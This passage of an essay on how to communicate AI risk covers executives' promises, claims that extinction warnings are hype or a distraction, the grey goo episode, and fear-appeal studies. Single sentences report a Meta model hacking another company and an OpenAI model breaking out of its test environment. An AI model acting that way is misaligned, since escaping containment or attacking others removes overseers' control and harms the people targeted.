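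Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did the opposite of Amodei and promised more. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Call us whatever the hell you want'* that Meta had launched an advertising campaign in July that used nostalgia to sell its AI future. In August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom". He argued that people had feared being left behind by every great technology, and that each time more of them had ended up prosperous, healthy and free. He wanted everyone to have their own superintelligence.

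Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, conceded that this was refreshing at first glance (Austin (2026), *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*). But only days earlier, a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Listeners also remembered Zuckerberg's previous promises. In the podcast discussion *Why people aren't buying Mark Zuckerberg's AI future* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Bellan said he had once offered people a way to talk to their friends, but they got "ragebaiting and advertisements".

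Altman preferred to promise "more power and personal freedom", including a boom in small businesses. He parodied his industry's usual pitch as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", according to the Free Press Journal. The parody is a good criticism of promising cures, which gives listeners nothing to do but wait. But power is harder to promise. Amodei conceded in the same series of posts that AI tends by its nature to concentrate power (Fortune), and listeners may reasonably ask whether their new power includes a say over OpenAI.

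The mood changed in September, after Coxon resigned. Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and called for a slowdown. Altman agreed about slowing down the most advanced models, but in October he said people would have to accept "some bad things" in exchange for the benefits. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he wanted firm action against "really catastrophic risks" but would not give up wide access to AI just to prevent every scam and hack. His message is more honest than promising that everything will be wonderful, but it is less reassuring, particularly for people who expect to experience harms such as scams and don't expect benefits such as help starting a business.

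In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, Joe Wilkins (2026) saw all this as little more than public relations. He argued that executives treat anger about data centers and low-quality AI content as a problem of "trust" that they can fix with cheerful messages. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, even a reader who liked Altman's 2025 post called him "hardly a disinterested observer".

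Most listeners can't check a forecast about biology in 2035, so they have to judge the person making it. This can lead them to dismiss an executive who has a stake in AI but is right. People who warn about AI have interests too, such as selling books and pleasing donors. The optimistic script in the Engagious focus groups met with similar disbelief. Researchers and doctors with no shares in an AI company would probably be more convincing, especially if they described something AI had already done for a patient.

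### Keeping quiet about danger

If promises don't work, a company might at least stop talking about risks. Gioino (2026) recommends something similar in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. She argues that when Amodei calls Anthropic the safe AI company, he reminds people that AI is dangerous, a mistake that airlines learned long ago to avoid.

Gioino draws on the historian Richard Popp's study of early airline advertising. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Airlines still have to give safety briefings, but many have turned them into short films and songs. She cites Pan Am as a cautionary example. It advertised its security in the 1980s while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights, and in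 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

The psychology is plausible, since a pilot who announced that the plane probably wouldn't crash would alarm the passengers. But Pan Am is a strange example to use against Amodei, because he says his industry's product could be very dangerous, whereas Pan Am told its passengers that they were safe. In 1992 an American jury found Pan Am guilty of willful misconduct over its security. The advertisements looked terrible afterwards because they were reassuring and wrong, so the story is at least as much a warning to Zuckerberg.

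The airlines of the 1930s could also leave danger out of their advertisements because the American government already licensed pilots and investigated crashes, and passengers knew from newspapers that planes could crash. AI has far fewer inspectors, and people inside the companies know the most about the risks. If they say nothing, the public may learn of a problem only after an accident or from someone who resigns.

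People need information about AI as citizens and not just as customers, because even those who never use it may lose a job to it, or worse. An airline advertisement, by contrast, only had to sell tickets, and a nervous traveler could take the train.

Gioino's evidence that safety talk hurts Anthropic is that Americans distrust AI. But the Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac polls she cites are about AI or business in general. To support her argument, a poll would have to show that people trust Anthropic less than rivals who talk less about safety. She also mentions that Anthropic's reputation for safety has reassured corporate customers. Volvo has sold cars on safety for decades without persuading people that cars are too dangerous to buy, because it had seat belts to show them. An AI company may likewise do best to talk about safety when it can point to something as concrete.

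### The retreat from grey goo

Scientists have tried before to calm people about a machine that might destroy the world. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If a machine needs 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

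In Drexler's example, self-replicating machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they had enough raw materials, but they would run out very soon. He still worried that machines tough enough to feed on living things might turn the whole biosphere to dust, which he called the "gray goo problem".

Drexler's book was mostly hopeful, but the grey goo was easier to remember than the rest. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* featured a swarm of tiny machines that killed people. In early 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, and that April British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression. In December the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, who thought such machines were impossible,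 accused Drexler and his circle in *Chemical & Engineering News* of having "scared our children".

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in *Nanotechnology* in June 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that nobody would need self-copying machines that could survive on their own. A factory could consist of tiny machines that were fixed in place and could not live off natural materials or mutate. They thought grey goo would be very difficult to build and bring little reward, and that governments should forbid it anyway. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He and Phoenix did not claim that nanotechnology was safe. They thought people would find it easier to build weapons than grey goo, and that an arms race was the bigger problem.

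In July the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report for the British government. They judged self-copying machines too remote to need regulation and concentrated on whether very small particles might be toxic, as did much of the later policy debate. This outcome is weak evidence that calm explanation works, because a survey for the report had found little public fear even before Phoenix and Drexler's paper appeared. Of about 1,000 British people questioned in January 2004, only 29% had heard of nanotechnology. Of the 19% who could say roughly what it was, 68% thought it would improve life and 4% that it would make life worse.

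Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie (2004) surveyed 1,536 Americans by telephone and also found more hope than worry. The benefit people wanted most was better detection and treatment of disease, which suggests that Amodei was right to promise it. But they had little trust in business leaders to protect them from the risks, which suggests that the promise should have come from someone who doesn't run a company.

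So the alarm was mostly among journalists, campaigners and scientists, and the paper did not have to calm a frightened public. It is still a good model in one respect, because Phoenix and Drexler gave a technical reason to worry less by describing a design without the dangerous property. Altman cannot yet do this for superintelligence, which he says people still have to make safe.

Even after that paper, Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, finds it plausible that someone could invent a grey goo that is easy to make and hard to stop. He thinks something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when early organisms filled the air with oxygen. He wants optimists to accept von Neumann's 1955 argument that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. For example, the knowledge that would help an AI design vaccines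 could also help someone design a disease. A speaker who promises the vaccines without mentioning this risk gives an incomplete description of the technology.

### A good future can be frightening too

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argued that people today would find a truly good future disturbing because it would be better than the present. If someone brought Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Speakers who try to reassure the public generally assume that a pleasant future will also sound pleasant. Writers who try to make utopia comforting usually make it dull.

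He tested this by inventing a world full of arguably good ideas that offended him. One idea was that people would keep scientific knowledge secret so that everyone could have the fun of discovering it, and talking about science in public would be as rude as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he began to find this world attractive. He also warned that a shocking idea isn't necessarily right, since most shocking changes would make things worse.

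Amodei's essay gives some support to this argument. Along with the cures, he expects parents to screen embryos to prevent most genetic disease, and he thinks screening could prevent most mental illness too. He considers this good news, though he expects screening for mental illness to be controversial. Many people would find such screening more frightening than anything in Altman's post. Some would object on moral grounds rather than out of shock, so a speaker should not assume that they only need time to get used to it.

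Gradualists can reply that Yudkowsky was writing about people who arrive in the future "without slow adaptation", whereas everyone will get there one day at a time. But this reply works only if change is slow, and the executives also promise that it will be fast. If AI compresses a century of medicine into ten years, its patients will be like people from 1926 who have a decade to get used to the medicine of 2026. They would welcome antibiotics but might need longer to think about test-tube babies. So a speaker will find it hard to promise both gentle change and an end to cancer within ten years.

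Describing a good future may still help some people. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that his essays on the subject had made them much happier, because they had assumed that everyone would die in some apocalypse, probably from climate change. Another reader doubted that a story about a nicer life would help people who found their own miserable, and suspected that it would make them unhappier with the life they had.

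## Treating talk of apocalypse as hype or distraction

Zuckerberg complained that AI developers fill public debate with doom. Many of his industry's harshest critics also want the talk of human extinction to stop, but because they think it helps the companies.

The critics' case combines two claims. The hype claim is that warning of extinction advertises how powerful AI is. The distraction claim is that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does and from governments that fail to prevent it. Either claim could be true without the other. A warning might impress investors without making anyone care less about lost jobs, or it might push lost jobs out of the news and scare investors away.

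### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes a careful case that apocalyptic warnings work as hype. AI is enormously expensive to build, and its business model is still speculative. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market debuts. Investors who pay that much expect the most powerful technology in history, and warnings that AI could end history make it sound that powerful. If AI can wipe out civilization, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He also points out that Elon Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, in much the same terms, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed.

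Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warnings also make AI sound more like a mind than it is. In his view, a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers notice a regular pattern in its behavior and call it a goal because doing so helps them predict what the model will do. People who warn of extinction then treat the goal as a real cause that can hide itself and produce further goals, such as staying switched on. Listeners may conclude that a company has built something with a will of its own.

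This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but an AI can be dangerous whether or not it "wants" anything. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment.

Companies can also make a model sound more independent by leaving out the help it received. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a frightening story about OpenAI's GPT-4 that writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have helped to spread. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's training and failures, but did not mention the prompts and other help that people gave the model. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, so the magazine suspects that a scary one is valuable advertising. Still, a company that volunteers its failures deserves some credit, and the same critics would surely object if it published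 none.

AI companies struggle to warn the public without arousing suspicion. VandeHei and Allen observe that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up, people will suspect hypocrisy or marketing. The companies also work with new models for weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't check. This early access may explain why insiders are more worried than everyone else, but it also makes exaggerating easier.

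Campaigners can't escape the suspicion of hype by talking about job losses instead of extinction. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, published in April, Olson (2026) wrote that extinction had gone out of fashion among technology leaders and that mass unemployment had replaced it as their frightening sales pitch. Talk of extinction returned five months later.

### Warnings as a distraction

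In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard argues that talk of existential risk gives tech executives a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that everyone can already see. Whether they mean what they say matters little to her. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But the executives spoke within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which is a simpler explanation for the timing.

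The journalist Karl Bode also blames the press. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) complains that coverage of Coxon hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, although he thinks the deadlier problem is that American regulators no longer function. He concedes that criminals could use AI to make bioweapons or attack a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. But he wrongly describes the warnings as claims that software will gain human awareness; a machine with no awareness could be just as dangerous.

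The people Bode attacks should share his concern about regulators, because a government that can't stop an insurer from using faulty software to deny medical care is unlikely to cope with a superintelligence.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings about existential risk have already distorted the European Union's AI Act. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in 1953, when American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives found a better method, which is to talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small. Until a few years ago, "AI risks" in government documents meant proven problems such as discrimination. Then in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European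 Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that fear of extinction led her to weaken the law, though the order of events is suggestive. Someone who took the statement seriously would have had more reason to strengthen the law.

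In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) adds that false alarms erode public trust. He lists failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and says that people no longer know what to believe. The title is an awkward choice, though, because the wolf in the fable does eventually come.

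Not every critic thinks Coxon should have kept quiet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, and blames the constant focus on it for making AI's real harms worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also defends Coxon against personal attacks. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could report what people there were thinking, even if they were wrong. Reporters can treat an insider as a good witness to his colleagues' fears, but he still has to give reasons for agreeing with them.

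### Taking AI seriously without predicting the apocalypse

A critic who only tells people to ignore extinction may leave them thinking that AI isn't very important. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who have often criticized both hype and doom, recommend a more useful approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change. When Kapoor and Narayanan earlier called AI "normal" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they explained that they would also call electricity normal, so they didn't mean that AI was minor.

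Kapoor and colleagues place attitudes to AI on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Executives who promise a century of progress in a few years rate the potential high and the bottlenecks low. Many campaigners who want to halt AI do the same, because they too expect the outcome to depend entirely on what AI can do. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them, rate the potential low and the bottlenecks high. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

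Their main example is medicine. An optimist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A skeptic answers that new drugs need clinical trials, which take years. The conversation usually ends there, but they would go on to ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulations.

They also want society to become resilient enough to withstand accidents and misuse even when the AI isn't safe. The bookkeeper's cousin was recommending resilience when he asked whether her firm could keep one person who knew how to do the accounts. A speaker who follows this approach can ask hospital staff which services would fail if their software did, and whether they could manage without it. Listeners can answer without believing in superintelligence, and they can start acting on their answers the next day.

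The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris worries that exaggeration is keeping people from understanding AI. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Kapoor and colleagues fit best under normalcy, though they use the word "transformative," which is strong for that category.

Soares could reply that a superintelligence would get around the bottlenecks, and that a spare bookkeeper wouldn't help much. Part of this dispute is about whether AI can take over AI research, as in Good's loop. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing it repeatedly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. If later agents do much better, Kapoor and colleagues will need to change their message. They wrote the essay to announce a new research organization, and they haven't tested its message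 on the public.

### Extinction headlines and present worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

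The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

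Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than those who read nothing. The table gives the difference between these two groups.

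| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** (five-point scale), +0.31 (ten-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 (five-point), +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The February ratings used a five-point scale, and the ratings of likelihood and impact used a ten-point one. Bold marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three "significant" results even if the headlines had no effect on anything:

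69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

The extinction headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm rose, although only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. The seventh, from May, fell by 0.42, as the critics would predict, but the drop narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June study found no such drop, and it measured impact more thoroughly because participants rated every statement in each category instead of one chosen at random.

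People in every group, including those who had just read about the end of humanity, also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

So the evidence goes against the strong version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage could have a different effect. People can also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper has to choose which risks to put on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

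### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The critics mostly worry about companies and governments, which an experiment with headlines can't cover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected what critics had said in the press and turned it into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks. It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
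2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from addressing the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the growth better, since it excited investors and frightened other people at about the same time. Investors could also fund work on present harms, though the argument would be stronger with evidence that they do.

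Executives are prominent in policy debates about AI, but academics and many others signed the extinction statement alongside them. Powerful companies have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. Swoboda and colleagues agree that a campaign for self-regulation can distract lawmakers, but they don't think companies need to talk about extinction to run one.

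Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's head called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That same year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks. A company that wanted people to talk about danger would have little reason to do that. Swoboda and colleagues admit that vague talk about future machines could distract people if it played down current harms, but a company that tried this might frighten the public into demanding more regulation.

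They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't fixed, so people who start to worry about one risk may notice others. But they concede there is probably *some* distraction. For example, someone worried about superintelligence may see little point in spending money to remove bias from training data.

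The analysis is most convincing about causes, because critics often assume that the warnings caused something that merely came after them. It is weaker on whether the warnings draw attention away from other issues. California's governor vetoed the catastrophe bill, but legislators had still spent much of a session on it, and critics would say they should have spent that time on something else. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has taken a side in the dispute.

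Researchers have therefore largely not tested whether talk of extinction takes funding, news space and legislators' time away from other AI problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that groups working on AI ethics kept their funding as worry about extinction grew, but those groups might have received more if it hadn't grown. A better test would compare otherwise similar donors, newspapers or legislatures that gave extinction different amounts of attention. Researchers could start with the weeks around Coxon's resignation, counting stories about data centers, child safety and biased software before and after his post.

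The philosopher Huw Price thinks that even critics who are right about the competition for attention may draw the wrong conclusion. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Passenger planes have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. A 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times higher. Critics who dismiss the danger therefore need to be extraordinarily sure, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

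The science writer Philip Ball would ask where the 1% came from. His larger objection, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is that the industry sets the terms of debate and journalists assume that the people building a technology must understand its dangers best. Price accepts that such probabilities are rough and disputed, but thinks people have to work with them anyway. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put it near one in 100. Price's rule shows only that somebody should investigate the danger, not how often an editor should put it on the front page.

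### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

To test the hype claim, a listener needs evidence that would be more likely if the speaker were sincere than if the speaker were selling something. Suppose you think the chances are even. If an executive would give the same warning 90% of the time either way, hearing it tells you nothing:

0.9 / 0.9 = 1

Now suppose that an employee gives up valuable shares to speak freely. Perhaps 5% of sincere people would do that, but only 0.1% of people who just wanted to promote the company:

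0.05 / 0.001 = 50

The odds that this person is sincere are now 50 to 1. The percentages are invented, but they show why a warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it.

People who have left the companies do well by this test, as do people who want AI development halted, since someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to ask for a ban. A LessWrong post, *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose millions of dollars in OpenAI shares. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they warned Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI and advised Amodei against building ever larger models. They have a commercial interest in their book, but they don't sell AI products.

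The evidence about executives is harder to interpret. Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, found that most leaders of technology companies played down the danger. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. This suggests that talk of doom doesn't help most companies sell AI, but a small company trying to attract investors may need a more dramatic story than Amazon does.

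The timing of these statements is also inconclusive evidence of hype. The LessWrong post notes that Amodei published his cheerful essay about cures in 2024, while Anthropic was raising a lot of money and a cynic would have expected a frightening one. But the warnings in 2026 came as Anthropic and OpenAI were considering stock market listings.

Altman's record is consistent with both sincere fear and hype. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he didn't mention that threat to Congress in 2023, and listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation instead. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015 and toned it down as his company grew. A reader replied that Altman's behavior also fits someone who talked about the danger to raise money and stopped once it got in the way.

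### Sincere warnings that still sell

Serazio and Seymour never denied that these warnings are sincere. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. In Jacobin, he argues that sincere fear can even justify building AI, because people who think it could kill everyone may decide they should build it before someone less careful does.

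This version of the hype claim is about how warnings affect an audience, so resignations and surrendered shares can't refute it. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether people who hear that AI could kill everyone become more willing to buy it or invest in it. Hoes and Gilardi showed that extinction headlines make AI seem more capable of catastrophe, but someone can believe that and still not want to use it. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026, which is some evidence against the idea that doom attracts investors, though share prices fall for many reasons.

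The warnings could be true even if they help sell AI. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore ask people to judge the arguments about AI itself instead of the motives of executives.

Speakers who accept this can still avoid advertising for the companies. For example, when they retell the GPT-4 story, they can mention that people prompted and helped the model. This makes the story less impressive, but listeners who look it up later won't feel misled.

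## Does alarm change minds or shut people down?

People who argue about how to discuss AI tend to assume they know how fear affects listeners. Soares thinks a plain warning makes people take the danger seriously, while Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes most people stop paying attention. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people think or do. Most of these messages were meant to get people to stop smoking, drive safely or look after their teeth. There is plenty of evidence on fear in general, but much less on fear of AI.

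Early research suggested that alarm can shut people down. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. Their attention wanders, they turn on the speaker and reject the arguments, or they forget the message and play down the threat. People who have brought up extinction in casual conversation have probably met all three reactions.

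### Weighing the threat, then the response

Fear appeals sometimes work, and later researchers wanted to know when. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, in which a listener makes two judgments, one after the other.

Listeners first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the rest of the message. If it seems serious, they become frightened and go on to judge the response that the speaker recommends. That judgment depends on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker, for example, may be sure both that quitting prevents cancer and that she will never manage to quit.

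People's response depends on the second judgment. They try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something useful, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes both reactions. A driver frightened by a message about texting at the wheel can ease that fear by stopping, or by deciding that they are one of the people who text safely, which leaves them in as much danger as before.

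Witte argued that fear leads people to reject a message, and that they accept it because of what they think about the threat and the recommended response. A speaker therefore wants to convince listeners that the danger is serious and that something can be done about it, without frightening them more than necessary.

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told reporters that he could do nothing to control where AI was going, is close to a textbook case of someone who accepts a threat but sees no way to respond to it. If Witte is right, a vivid account of superintelligence would only frighten him more, and the easiest way for him to get rid of the fear would be to stop thinking about superintelligence. He might react differently to a proposed law on self-driving trucks if he believed it could pass.

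Campaigners can easily misuse this model by assuming that everyone who disagrees with them is in denial. Someone who calls extinction nonsense may be managing their fear, or may have considered the argument and found it weak. One way to find out is to suggest a remedy that would plausibly work. This should make someone in denial more willing to consider the danger, but it gives no reason to reconsider if they found the argument weak.

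### What the health experiments found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The experiments measured different things on different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure called *d*:

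d = (average with the frightening message − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much individuals typically vary. Across all the samples, *d* was 0.29, so the average person who saw the frightening message moved further in the recommended direction than about 61% of those who did not. If the messages had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| Comparison | *d* |
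|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| Message said that the response works or that people can do it | 0.43 |
| Message said neither | 0.21 |
| Message asked for a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Message asked for repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| Very frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 |

So Witte was right that a message does better with a remedy. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages without one still helped a little on average, contrary to the common claim that such messages backfire. They also found no kind of audience or recommended behavior for which fear appeals did harm overall.

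In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison (last row), adding more fear to a moderately frightening message made almost no difference in either direction. Someone writing about AI can probably leave out extra frightening details once the danger is clear.

Peters (2012), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria, counting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, not just what they said. Only six studies qualified. In those, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and Peters concluded that people should use threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that they leave the audience feeling able to respond. Six studies is a small sample, but Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged behavior together with attitudes and intentions, which a message can easily improve without changing what people do.

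Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) found in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that, across 158 comparisons, frightening messages were more effective when they included evidence that the recommended action works. Assuring the audience that they could take the action had no detectable added benefit. This result is tentative because only one of the experiments they analyzed varied the two kinds of information independently. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports an experiment in which adding coping advice to a health warning had no clear effect on people's intentions, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

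Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples used to study fear appeals, so some messages may have worked by making people angry or disgusted.

### How far AI resembles smoking

Most of these experiments concerned health, where people can usually protect themselves. A tetanus vaccination, for example, makes a person safer even if nobody else gets one. But writing to a representative about AI reduces a person's risk only if many other people write too, a law passes, companies obey it and other countries adopt something similar.

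Bigsby and Albarracín's result is awkward for campaigners. They can easily tell people that anyone can write a letter, which is a claim about self-efficacy, but they will find it much harder to show that the letter will make a difference, and that seems to be what matters. Engagious's script at least described measures that sound as if they could work, such as testing and a kill switch. Jacob Coxon's resignation post gave people outside the field nothing to do.

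Messages about the environment are a closer comparison for AI than messages about smoking, since both AI and the environment are shared problems that individuals can be asked to help with. The two large analyses found different effects for environmental messages. Bigsby and Albarracín found almost no effect (*d* = 0.06), compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped the environment with other social issues and found an effect of 0.24, close to their overall average. Both the 0.06 and the 0.24 come from only about a dozen samples. A warning about AI might therefore work nearly as well as a typical health warning, or hardly at all.

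Two other differences probably make fear appeals less effective for AI. Nobody disputes that cancer exists, but a listener can dismiss superintelligence before considering the recommended response. The volunteers in these experiments were also mostly young and female. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work slightly better on women, so the average effect may be a little smaller for an audience with as many men as women.

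Frightening messages do not seem to be especially annoying. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports that messages about what people stand to lose provoked no more reactance (resistance to being steered) than messages about what they stand to gain. Messages that did make people angry tended to persuade them less.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues have a more specific reason for expecting extinction messages to fail. They rely on terror management theory, a body of psychological research on how people cope with knowing they will die. According to the theory, thinking about death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing beliefs. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore get people's attention but lead them to dismiss it. The researchers suspect that people who work on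 AI safety are unusually able to face such messages, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of doing so.

The health experiments allow a rough test of this claim, because 89 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* involved messages that mentioned death. Terror management theorists say that people first push the thought of death away, then later pursue longer-term goals such as healthy living. If they are right, a message that mentions death should do badly at first and better after a delay. This table gives the average *d*, with the number of samples in brackets.

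| When researchers measured the result | Message mentioned death | Message did not |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 0.16 (70) | 0.34 (124) |
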